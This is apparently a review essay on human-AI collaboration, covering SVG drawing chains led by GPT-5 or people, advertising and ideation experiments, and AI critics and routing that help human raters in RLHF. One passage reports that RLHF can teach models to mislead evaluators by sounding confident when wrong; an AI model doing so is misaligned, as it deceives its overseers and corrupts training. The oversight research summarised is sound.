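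The prompt may have encouraged this. In round 1, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-5 to describe the picture in detail. In later rounds, they gave it the picture and the current code, with only a general explanation that it should use words to make the drawing more like the picture. They did not try asking for the single most serious difference between the picture and the drawing, which would have been a fairer test of whether GPT-5 can give good instructions.

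GPT-5 was also at a disadvantage in the main experiment because it saw the target as a picture but the current drawing only as code. The researchers therefore ran some chains in which GPT-5 saw the drawing as an image, and others in which it saw both the image and the code. Neither set improved over the rounds, and both ended significantly below the human-led chains.

The size of the gap is less clear. The earlier version of the paper reports a gap of 1.14 points with the image alone and 0.55 with image and code together, compared with about 0.95 in the main experiment. Seeing both may have helped GPT-5 considerably, even though it did not produce steady improvement. Each of these tests had only ten chains, so it's hard to be sure.

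### A richer form of AI feedback

A selector that returns only "1" or "2" gives the next instructor no reason for its choice. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a method in which a model compares the best version so far with a new candidate, picks one, and explains why it is better and how to improve it. The generator receives all the explanations so far when it makes the next attempt.

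Lee and colleagues used this method to draw unicorns, robots, mushrooms and city skylines in SVG, in five styles. GPT-5-mini compared the rendered images twice, in opposite orders, and its choice counted only if it was the same both times. After five rounds, the drawings won at least half of their comparisons with the best drawings from direct requests for every combination of subject and style. For most combinations, they won every comparison.

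This result doesn't necessarily contradict the decline in the AI-led chains, because a model of the kind that guided the improvements also judged the results. The experiment shows that the loop can improve drawings by such a model's standards, but not that people would prefer them. The task was also easier in one respect, because any convincing unicorn would do, whereas each animal drawing had to match a particular picture.

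Hu and colleagues tried a version of Feedback Descent on their animal drawings and found no improvement over the rounds. It was a poor test, because both examples of feedback in their appendix state that neither drawing had displayed and that the selector was choosing the first as a placeholder. Two examples can't show how often this happened. In the main experiments the selector returned only a number, so a similar failure would not have been visible in its output.

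### Other models

Hu and colleagues repeated the AI-led chains with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as instructor and selector, while GPT-5 still wrote the code. In the earlier version of the paper, Claude's chains ended at a rating of 2.32 and Gemini's at 1.93. On the same ratings, GPT-5's chains ended at about 1.83 and the human-led ones at about 2.78.

Claude therefore closed about half the gap, and its interval, from 1.98 to 2.85, includes the human-led average. Neither model's drawings improved over the rounds, but they didn't clearly get worse. Hu and colleagues take these results as evidence of a general limitation of current AI systems. The three models they tested do seem to share the lack of improvement, but the collapse may be largely specific to GPT-5.

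### Chains that mix people and AI

An organisation that can't afford a person in every round might try using one in some rounds. In another set of chains, people did both the instructing and the selecting in 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the rounds, and GPT-5 did both in the rest.

| Share of rounds done by people | Likeness in rounds 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.70 |
| 75% | 2.23 |
| 50% | 2.02 |
| 25% | 1.85 |
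| 0% | 1.68 |

Chains with more human rounds produced better drawings, but none of the mixed chains improved over time. Giving GPT-5 a quarter of the rounds removed almost half of the human advantage. If each human round contributed equally, the three mixed chains would have scored about 2.45, 2.19 and 1.94, but all three scored lower. This is consistent with a bad AI round also spoiling the human rounds that follow it. The evidence that the smallest human share helped is weak. Its improvement over the all-AI chains had a p-value of 0.056, and Hu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which produce lower p-values than the more usual two-sided tests.

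Using people for one job in every round looks more efficient than using them for both jobs in some rounds. People who only selected achieved 2.27, about the same as people who did both jobs in three quarters of the rounds, and people who only instructed achieved 2.88. So a designer who wants to reduce human effort should probably have people do all the instructing and GPT-5 do the selecting.

### GPT-5 as a rater

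GPT-5 also rated the drawings from the main human-led and AI-led chains, scoring them about two points higher than people did. Across all rounds, people rated the human-led drawings 0.68 points higher than the AI-led ones, while GPT-5 rated them 0.06 points lower, which was not a significant difference.

In the early rounds, GPT-5 rated the AI-led drawings 0.34 points higher, although people saw little difference between the two sets. Hu and colleagues interpret this as GPT-5 preferring its own creations. But GPT-5 had written the code for every drawing in both sets, so only the instructions differed. GPT-5's instructions called for far more detail, which may be why it rated those drawings higher. Ratings by Claude or Gemini would help to separate these explanations, since other models might also favor detail but should not share a preference for GPT-5's work.

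*Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle* (Glaser, 2025) reports a similar result from an informal test. Glaser asked several models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, look at the result and keep improving it until they judged it good enough. Most kept the composition of their first draft and added details such as extra spokes. GPT-5-Codex's first draft was a confusing stack of pelican parts, and its revisions made the stack more elaborate. Glaser thought some models mistook complexity for quality. He ran each model or setting only once and used no independent raters, so the evidence is only suggestive.

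### How much evaluation can people delegate?

Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set the direction and can leave evaluation to AI. Their results support letting AI choose between two versions when a person is instructing, but not delegating evaluation in general, because the instructor has already done much of it. For example, a person who asks for a longer neck has already judged that the neck is too short. In the best-scoring chains, a person looked for faults in every round, and GPT-5 only decided whether the latest attempt to fix them had worked.

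The AI selector also had the advantage of seeing the target, which it often couldn't do in practice. The animal picture stood in for the idea in a programmer's or designer's mind. Someone designing a logo may have no picture to show the model, and may discover what they want only by rejecting versions. An AI selector would then have to guess the target from the instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how well it would do that.

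GPT-5's ratings are another reason for caution. A model that couldn't tell human-led drawings from worse AI-led ones would be a poor judge of whether a finished drawing is good enough, even if it can choose between two versions of the same giraffe. Also, most of a drawing's faults can be seen by looking at it, which is often not true of professional code.

Good instructors may also be harder to find for other kinds of work. Almost anyone can see what is wrong with a drawing of a giraffe, and these participants needed no knowledge of SVG. A person who couldn't identify the faults in a legal contract would give worse instructions, and the human advantage might shrink or disappear.

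### Tests with newer systems

Later work suggests that models can learn to correct their own drawings. *IntroSVG* (2026) trains a single model as both generator and critic. The model draws from a written request, criticizes the rendered image and revises the code. Its drawings improved on automatic measures over up to three rounds. *RefineSVG* (2026) trains a model for a task closer to the animal drawings, in which software compares the drawing with a target image and gives the model a map of the differences. The map shows where the current drawing is wrong, which GPT-5's instructions mostly did not.

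Without special training, smaller models still have trouble revising their drawings. Perlman, Beetham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Constrained Iterative Refinement for Scalable Vector Graphics Generation with Off-the-Shelf VLMs*, tested two Qwen3.5 models that could see their drawings and revise them. When the models copied a picture in a single attempt, 63 per cent of the results were valid SVG. That fell to 11 per cent when they redrew the whole picture up to ten times. The valid images were slightly closer to the target than before on one measure and equally close on another. Perlman and colleagues think small models struggle to connect a visible fault with the code that caused it.

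Larger models may be better at this. In the follow-up to *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, Glaser named Gemini 3 Pro the clear winner after it revised its pelican through ten versions, but the drawings in the animal chains did not improve when the same model gave the instructions and made the selections. A model may find it easier to choose the next change to its own drawing than to explain that change to another model, or Glaser may have judged more generously than the raters.

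OpenAI has since released several newer models. *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026) compares pelicans drawn by GPT-6 Astra and three GPT-5.6 models, but each drawing is a single attempt with no instructor or selector. None of these later tests compares a newer model with people as instructors, so the human advantage of about one point applies to GPT-5. It could be much smaller with a model that is better at spotting what is wrong with a drawing.

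## Advertising copy and business ideas: the person writes, the machine comments

In the best of the drawing chains, a person pointed out faults and a model corrected them. A writer can reverse these roles by writing the text and asking a model to point out its faults. In the more familiar arrangement, the model writes a draft and the person edits it. Advertising is a good place to compare these two ways of writing because clicks measure how well the copy worked on its intended audience.

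### Ghostwriter and sounding board

Chen and Chan (2024), in *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy. Some worked without AI, some used a language model as a "ghostwriter" that wrote the draft, and some used it as a "sounding board" that commented on their own writing. Chen and Chan counted the clicks on the ads on major social media platforms. *Generative AI and Creativity* lists the study as having 355 participants and using GPT-4.

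Experts who used the ghostwriter did worse than experts without AI, and non-experts got no significant benefit from it. Comments from the AI improved the non-experts' advertisements enough to close the gap with the experts, and the content of their copy became more like the experts'. Chen and Chan claim a benefit from comments only for non-experts.

Suppose a café owner writes "Our coffee is great and our staff are friendly". An AI acting as a sounding board might object that this gives nobody a reason to come today. The owner, who knows the café is empty before nine, might then add a free second cup until nine. An AI acting as a ghostwriter, without knowing about the empty tables, might write "Start your morning the right way", and the owner might change only the name of the café.

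### Why experts lost

Chen and Chan attribute the experts' loss to anchoring on the machine's draft. As evidence, Kalman and Wan (2026) report in *Harnessing Abundance* that the ghostwritten advertisements were more alike than those in any other condition, and that people revised less when the model had written the draft. The drafts seem to have drawn experts towards generic copy.

A simple calculation shows why this would hurt experts more than non-experts. Let e be the quality of what a person would write alone and d the quality of the machine's draft. If editing leaves the final text a fraction a of the way from the person's own version to the machine's, its quality is (1 − a)e + ad. Compared with working alone, the change is

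a(d − e)

The draft therefore lowers the click rate of anyone who would have written a better advertisement than the model's. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an expert's advertisements get 12 clicks per 1,000 views, a non-expert's get 8 and the model's drafts get 9. With a = 0.7, the expert's rate falls to 9.9 and the non-expert's rises to 8.7, a gain small enough to miss in noisy click data. The formula ignores the chance that an editor combines the two versions into something better than either.

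Less revision and greater similarity could also mean that people were saving effort. An anchored expert tries to improve the draft but stays too close to it, whereas an expert who is saving effort hardly tries. Higher pay for better advertisements should help more if the experts were saving effort.

Machine drafts don't always make experts' work worse. Kalman and Wan also recount a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which 758 consultants did tasks such as generating ideas and persuasive writing. With GPT-4, below-average performers improved by 43 per cent and top performers by 17 per cent. The formula would explain the top performers' gain if GPT-4's drafts were better than their own on those tasks.

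### Better machine drafts

If d has risen since Chen and Chan's experiment, fewer experts should now lose from ghostwriting. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) suggests that it has. In a study of 400 people, advertisements that a model tailored to the reader's personality did about as well as those by human experts, receiving 51.1 per cent of preferences. In a second study, of 800 people, the model's advertisements used general persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and received 59.1 per cent. Both studies measured stated preferences, though, and people may not click on the advertisement they say they prefer.

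NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* describes experiments on visual advertisements in which those made entirely by AI had click-through rates up to 19 per cent higher than those made by human experts. Advertisements that humans made and AI then modified did not improve significantly, and the researchers think the existing design restricted what the AI could do. Starting from a human version may therefore be a disadvantage when the machine does the revising, although the experiments did not test machine comments.

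The evidence is still mixed. Peruta's study of 3,000 US consumers, *Research: AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (2026), found that AI advertisements did worse than human ones even when people couldn't tell them apart. An agency would need to compare its own writers with its own model before deciding which should draft.

### Rewrites, suggestions and questions

A model can comment in different ways. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to find new uses for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. They compared five conditions, and those with AI all used GPT-4.1.

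In the model-led condition, the person wrote an idea of up to ten words and the model rewrote it to make it more original and useful. In the suggestion condition, the model offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the one the person chose, and the person did the writing. In the question condition, the model used facts about car parts and analogies from other fields to help the person come up with three alternatives. The person chose one, and the model asked questions to help develop it. A fourth group used an ordinary chat assistant, and a fifth had no AI.

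Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The diversity score is the average distance between each idea's embedding and the mean embedding of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership of the idea from 1 to 7 and their mental effort from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Effort |
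|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Model makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the questions (d = 0.36) and the rewrites (d = 0.55) produced significantly better ideas than working without AI, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations, much like Hedges' g. The improvement is attributed to the human-led mode in general in the paper's abstract, but the suggestions made no significant difference. Rewriting scored 0.15 higher than questioning, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.21, so either could be better. The questions led to more diverse ideas than the rewrites did, and people felt more ownership of those ideas.

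Maier and colleagues also examined 20 conversations from each AI condition. In the model-led condition, 90 per cent of people simply accepted the rewrite. In the suggestion mode, 25 per cent added nothing of their own and 55 per cent added only minor details. Everyone in the question-mode sample developed their idea substantially, and 40 per cent also added a new one. One person started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls, then turned it into a system for detecting threats after the model mentioned that the cameras could see in low light and infrared.

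In that example, the model had supplied a useful fact, so the benefit may have come from its facts and analogies as much as from its questions. To separate the two, the comparison would need a condition with the same facts but no questions.

People using ordinary chat produced ideas as diverse as those from people using the question mode. But Maier and colleagues suggest that some participants ignored the task's constraints, which would make their ideas more varied without making them more useful.

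A second experiment asked 640 people to think of a product that British students could buy for less than £40. As in the first experiment, questions and single rewrites improved quality, by 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations, and suggestions did not. People felt more ownership after questions than after rewrites. The diversity results were less consistent across the two experiments. This time, suggestions produced much more diverse ideas than either single rewrites or a new condition in which the model made its changes in several steps. Questions did no better than the new condition.

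The students who rated these products also said how likely they would be to buy them. Products from the question mode averaged 2.51 and those from the step-by-step rewrites 2.50, compared with 2.34 for products from people without AI. Products from single rewrites averaged 2.24, despite their high ratings for quality. This exploratory comparison suggests that a polished description can make an idea look better without making people more likely to buy the product.

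### Who should supply the ideas?

A person can lead without writing the whole draft. In *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write one 1,000-word story alone on one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 on a second day. One group could only accept or reject what the model produced at every stage. A second group came up with the idea and wrote the outline unaided, then left the drafting and editing to the model and could again only accept or reject its work. A third used the model as a copilot throughout.

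The group that could only accept or reject wrote worse stories than the outliners (by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale) and the copilot group (by 0.32). The outliners and the copilot group did not differ significantly, so writing the sentences mattered less than contributing to the ideas. Stories by students without AI were the least similar to each other, scoring 0.647 on a measure of similarity, followed by those of the outliners (0.710), the copilot group (0.743) and the accept-or-reject group (0.779). Outlining therefore limited homogenisation but didn't prevent it, much as human plans did in the story-writing chains.

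Students in the accept-or-reject group were also less satisfied, and one felt "super removed" from the story. Hosanagar and Ahn found that good writers lost the most from this arrangement, which fits Chen and Chan's result for experts. But ChatGPT 3.5 was weak at writing by current standards, and the quality gap might be smaller with a better model.

### What people do when they can choose

Given a free choice, many people use a model as a ghostwriter. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. The consultants had to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive, with no instructions on how to involve the model. They worked in three ways:

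- "Cyborgs" (60 per cent) used the model for every part of the task, questioned its answers and asked it to check them.
- "Centaurs" (14 per cent) used it for selected jobs, such as learning about the industry or refining their own text, and kept control of the analysis.
- "Self-automators" (27 per cent) handed over the whole task and accepted the results with few or no changes.

Centaurs, who came closest to using the model as a sounding board, chose the correct brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs both wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the model to check a wrong answer and then believed its confident defence. A model may be a poor critic of its own work, as GPT-5 seemed to be when it selected drawings made from its own instructions.

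The consultants chose their own methods, so the experiment can't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Those who understood the problem well may have needed less help. There were only about 34 centaurs. Candelon and colleagues add that centaurs deepened their business expertise, cyborgs learned to use AI better and self-automators did neither. That is plausible, but only a later test without AI would show what each group had retained.

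Tulane University reports a similar pattern from a technology consulting firm, where researchers randomly assigned 250 employees to work with or without ChatGPT for a week. Those with ChatGPT had more novel and practical ideas, and the gain was largest for people who thought actively about how to approach their work.

People may also become more passive over time. In experiments by Luan and colleagues, which Kalman and Wan summarise, people who worked with a model for several rounds increasingly asked it for lists of ideas without developing them. The joint creativity of person and model did not improve. When the researchers told people to exchange criticism with the model and refine the ideas, joint creativity improved from round to round.

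### Rewarding originality

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether payment changes how people use a model. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half of each group had to use GPT-5 mini at least once but could otherwise use it however they liked. Jo and Raghavan offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for technical quality.

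With AI available, 91 per cent of the story writers and 83 per cent of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft. Of the story writers' requests, 30 per cent were for whole stories, 38 per cent for edits and 14 per cent for opinions or help with the story. The AI's full drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People usually revised the drafts or asked for something more specific, which made the final texts more varied.

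The originality bonus made the AI-assisted pitches significantly more diverse. It had a similar effect on the stories, but that trial was smaller and the difference was not significant. People who received this bonus kept using the model but copied less of its text. Story writers spent up to 50 per cent longer on their requests without a matching gain in diversity, so much of the improvement probably came from their own editing. Their texts were still less diverse than those of people without AI, and technical quality was slightly lower.

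This suggests that anchoring only partly explains why people stay close to a machine's draft. If a different bonus leads them to copy less, some of the copying must be a choice. But competition may also have contributed to the effect, because only the most original entries earned the first bonus, while anyone who met the standard could earn the second.

Participants who knew the AI tools better relied more on the tools' suggestions, and their texts were more alike.

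### Light editing of fluent abstracts

Fluent writing may also discourage people from editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) paid people with research expertise to prepare a scientific paper's abstract for an imaginary conference. Either a person or a model had written the abstract, and only some of the editors knew which. Other experts then decided whether to accept the edited abstract.

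Editors who didn't know the source made fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts, often because they found them more readable. For one abstract on 3D computer graphics, the edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another) was 99 for the AI version and 300 for the human version. Editors with PhDs revised the AI text more heavily than other editors did.

When editors knew the source, they edited both kinds of abstract by similar amounts, mainly because they changed human-written text less than when they didn't know it. Knowing that a model had written an abstract made little difference, so a label saying "written by AI" may do little to make editors more careful.

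The light editing may have been reasonable, since reviewers were about as likely to accept abstracts from either source. But abstracts with more edits did better, so some editors may have stopped too soon. Alternatively, the more careful editors may have made both more changes and better ones. Neither the edit counts nor the reviewers' decisions show whether an editor would notice a false claim in a well-written sentence.

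### Weak drafts, shared advice and extra effort

When people write first, a poor draft might limit what comments can achieve, but this is mostly conjecture. In Chen and Chan's experiment, comments brought non-experts up to the experts' level. Hosanagar and Ahn found that students who wrote well alone still wrote better with AI when they contributed ideas, so the person's ability affected the result. However, weaker writers did no better when the model supplied everything. Neither experiment tested what happens when the original idea is bad and the comments only improve how it is expressed.

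Some people may also be unable to use an AI's help. Kalman and Wan describe a telemarketing company where an AI found potential customers and people then tried to persuade them. The most skilled salespeople became more creative, while less skilled ones felt overwhelmed by the harder conversations and wanted standard answers.

There is some evidence that comments make different writers more alike. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, people's ideas moved closer to the average first idea after suggestions and further from it after questions. Suggestions did not reduce diversity in the second experiment, so the effect seems to depend on the task. In Chen and Chan's study, non-experts also became more like experts, but this improved their advertisements. It is still conjecture that thousands of writers would become noticeably alike after years of advice from one model.

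These experiments measured effort better than time, so they give only limited evidence on whether writing first and then answering comments is slower. Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference in total time between their three designs. All the groups finished faster with AI, by 36.2 per cent on average, although some of this may have come from practice the day before. Jo and Raghavan's story writers took 18.6 minutes with AI and 20.6 without it.

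The difference in effort is clearer. In Maier and colleagues' first experiment, people who answered the model's questions rated their mental effort at 60 out of 100, about the same as people who worked without AI (57) and much higher than people whose ideas the model rewrote (41).

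## Rating model answers: human judges helped by machine critics

When people judge answers to train a model, their mistakes can affect everything the model writes afterwards, whereas an editor who corrects a fluent abstract too lightly harms only that abstract.

### How preferences train a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the generator and the people are critics, often just selectors. The reward model judges in their place while the language model is being trained, so it repeats any consistent error in their choices many times.

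Suppose one answer confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine, and another states the right dose with some hesitation. Raters who don't look up the dose may prefer the first. If this happens often, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and the language model will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on people's approval can teach a model to persuade its evaluators even when it is wrong, so approval can rise without the answers becoming more correct.

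RLHF relies on it being easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. This becomes less true as models take on harder work, so researchers have given human judges a second model to critique the answers.

### Critics that help people find faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries by imitating criticisms people had written. They then asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long passages. Some worked alone, and others saw eight comments from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

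To check whether people found real faults, the researchers also had writers produce misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. People found the planted flaw 27 per cent of the time unaided and 45 per cent of the time with the model's comments. The writers judged 73 per cent of the unaided criticisms valid and 71 per cent of the aided ones. People made more criticisms with help, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, but the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

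The comments also lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries, from 5.6 out of 7 among unaided people to 4.9 among those with help. A model trained on the aided ratings would learn from real faults that unaided people missed, but also from supposed faults that didn't exist.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code and trained the critic itself with RLHF. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their ratings, then used it to train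 CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers were contractors from the group that helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and co-authors attribute the reviewers' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

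OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) compared critiques by unaided people, by CriticGPT, and by pairs in which a person started from CriticGPT's critique and could change it. The critiques covered bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a person had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 62.8 per cent of the time. The figure for the pairs was 60.4 per cent, which is the basis of the paper's claim that people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60 per cent of the time. The pairs' advantage over unaided people is augmentation, but these preferences give no sign of synergy, because CriticGPT did at least as well without the person.

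### Faults found and faults invented

The person was more useful for removing false claims. A critique that lists many problems is more likely to include the real bug, but it is also more likely to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had a program generate 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and keep the one with the highest value of

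reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which find more real faults but also invent more. Reviewers given CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them but less often added their own. Reviewers working with CriticGPT invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone, though more than people alone. They also balanced thoroughness against false claims better than CriticGPT did at any setting tested, a kind of synergy that isn't visible in the overall preferences. The researchers did not find out which balance would produce the best training data.

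They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it flagged a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have believed critiques that described nonexistent faults.

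Another experiment came closer to the choice RLHF raters make. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers had needed many attempts to obtain a correct solution to each problem, and the critic could not locate the errors in the wrong one in a single critique. Helping people list more faults therefore doesn't guarantee they will choose the better answer.

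### Sending only the doubtful answers to people

When a machine critic helps every human judge, developers still have to pay a judge for every answer. Routing instead uses a rule to decide which items go to a person and which to a machine. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. The reference labels were the majority verdicts of three trained fact-checkers.

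The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

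The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, individual people on 75.1 per cent, and majority votes among the people on 80.6 per cent, although an appendix gives the last figure as 84.7. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority votes 71.3 per cent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain is small because the people's 10.8-point advantage applied to only 15 per cent of the sentences.

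These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92 per cent of the time and the majority votes about 82 per cent, or 87 per cent using the appendix's figure. Using unaided people's verdicts on these sentences would have made the results less accurate.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked best on these same sentences, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The same threshold gave 90.3 per cent with a later round of human ratings, which is reassuring, but that round used the same sentences and AI verdicts.

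### Evidence without a verdict

People might do even better on the doubtful sentences if they could see some of the AI's work, but that work could also mislead them, because the AI is least reliable on these sentences. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups averaging 72 people and showed nine groups different parts or versions of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three groups. The final figure is an estimate based on the other figures in the table and the AI's own accuracy.

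| Help shown | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quoted evidence were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). People did better with them when the AI's verdict was right and no worse when the verdict was wrong. The AI may sometimes have found a useful page but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so a person who saw only the page could still get the right answer.

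Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts caused over-reliance. People became much more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong, so the overall gain was not significant. Showing only an overall verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance, but the effect of a verdict alone was not significant. Another group saw two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. This neither helped them when the AI was right nor harmed them when it was wrong, perhaps because the text was so long that they ignored it.

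Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80 per cent accurate. The bonus did not reduce their over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts, which suggests that they were not accepting these just to save effort.

A larger group of raters with the evidence reached 84.5 per cent by majority vote on the doubtful sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. The researchers compare this with 89.3 per cent from unaided people, but those unaided ratings came from the first round, while the later experiment was open to people who had already practised. When the researchers tested practised raters during the same period, routing was 90.5 per cent accurate with evidence and 90.3 per cent without it. Practice may therefore explain most of the apparent benefit. Showing practised raters everything, including the reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered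 overall accuracy to 88.9 per cent.

### When a human judgement is worth its cost

The threshold of 0.62 maximised accuracy without considering what the human ratings cost. A designer with a limited budget has to include the cost. Let h be the probability that a person judges an item correctly and a the probability that the machine does. If a correct judgement is worth V more than a wrong one, and asking the person costs k, the item should go to the person when

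(h − a)V > k

This is the override inequality applied to each item in advance, with a price on the person's time.

Suppose a company needs to label answers as acceptable or not. A human judgement costs £2, and a correct label is worth £20 more than a wrong one. Paying for a human judgement is then worthwhile only if the person is more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI.

| AI's confidence | Answers | AI right | Person right | Expected gain |
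|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 98% | 85% | −13 points |
| Medium | 200 | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Low | 100 | 55% | 75% | 20 points |

Only the low-confidence answers should go to people. This costs £200 and raises the number of correct labels from 901 to 921, or £10 per extra label. Sending the medium-confidence answers too would cost another £400 and add only four more, at £100 each. Sending everything to people would cost £2,000 and reduce the number of correct labels to 834.

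Under the rule, nobody will check the 14 wrong labels in the high-confidence group. Even if those errors were very harmful, raising V would not send them to a person, because people are less accurate than the AI on that group as a whole. The company would need another way to pick out suspicious cases, such as by the subject of the answer. It would also have to measure h again whenever it changed the help people received, or as they gained practice.

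### Sending part of an item

A person can judge just part of an item. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studies which parts of a document to send to a person when the budget allows only a few questions. The study fixes the number of questions in advance instead of weighing each question's value against its cost.

Their example is peer review for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided the review into ten aspects, such as clarity, originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model scores every aspect, a reviewer judges a few of them, and a statistical model combines the results to predict the paper's average reviewer score. In the simplest version, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

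R_j = β_j² × Var(H_j⊥)

H_j⊥ is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores don't predict. Its variance, Var(H_j⊥), measures how much that part differs between papers, and β_j measures how strongly it predicts the final score. Asking people about an aspect is worthwhile if the AI's scores leave much of the human judgement unexplained and the unexplained part affects the final score.

A large gap between the AI's scores and people's is not enough reason to ask a person. If a model always scores clarity two points too high, software can subtract two points. But if it gives every paper 7 for originality, its score doesn't help distinguish original papers from unoriginal ones, and a person has to judge. In the experiments, asking people about the two aspects with the largest predicted disagreement produced clearly worse predictions than using the formula.

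Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers from 2019 and 2021. Predictions from GPT-5-mini's scores alone missed the average reviewer score by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Predictions from human judgements of all ten aspects missed by 0.481, and those from GPT-5-mini's scores plus three human judgements missed by 0.475. When limited to three questions, the formula always selected originality, significance and support for claims, so a fixed list of those three would have done as well.

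The formula never chose ethics, because fewer than 4 per cent of the reviews discussed it. An aspect that rarely comes up adds little to average accuracy, even if its problems are serious when they occur. The researchers recommend that people always check such aspects, whatever the formula selects.

No reviewers took part in the experiment because a language model extracted the human judgements from old reviews. The system then had to predict the scores in those same reviews. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still achieved about 89 to 95 per cent of the improvement that all ten would have brought, so taking judgements and scores from the same review does not explain most of the result. It is less clear how much time the method would save, since a reviewer has to read the paper before judging even three aspects of it.

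### A broader test of help and routing

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which also had Jain as a senior author, tested help and routing on a much wider range of tasks, with less success. The study used 416 raters and 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as detecting deception by a model, recognising unsafe plans by AI agents and answering factual questions. The researchers chose datasets on which models scored below 70 per cent in an initial check, to leave room for people to contribute.

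Unaided people, voting in groups of three, were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer if either side had one, would therefore score 78.0 per cent.

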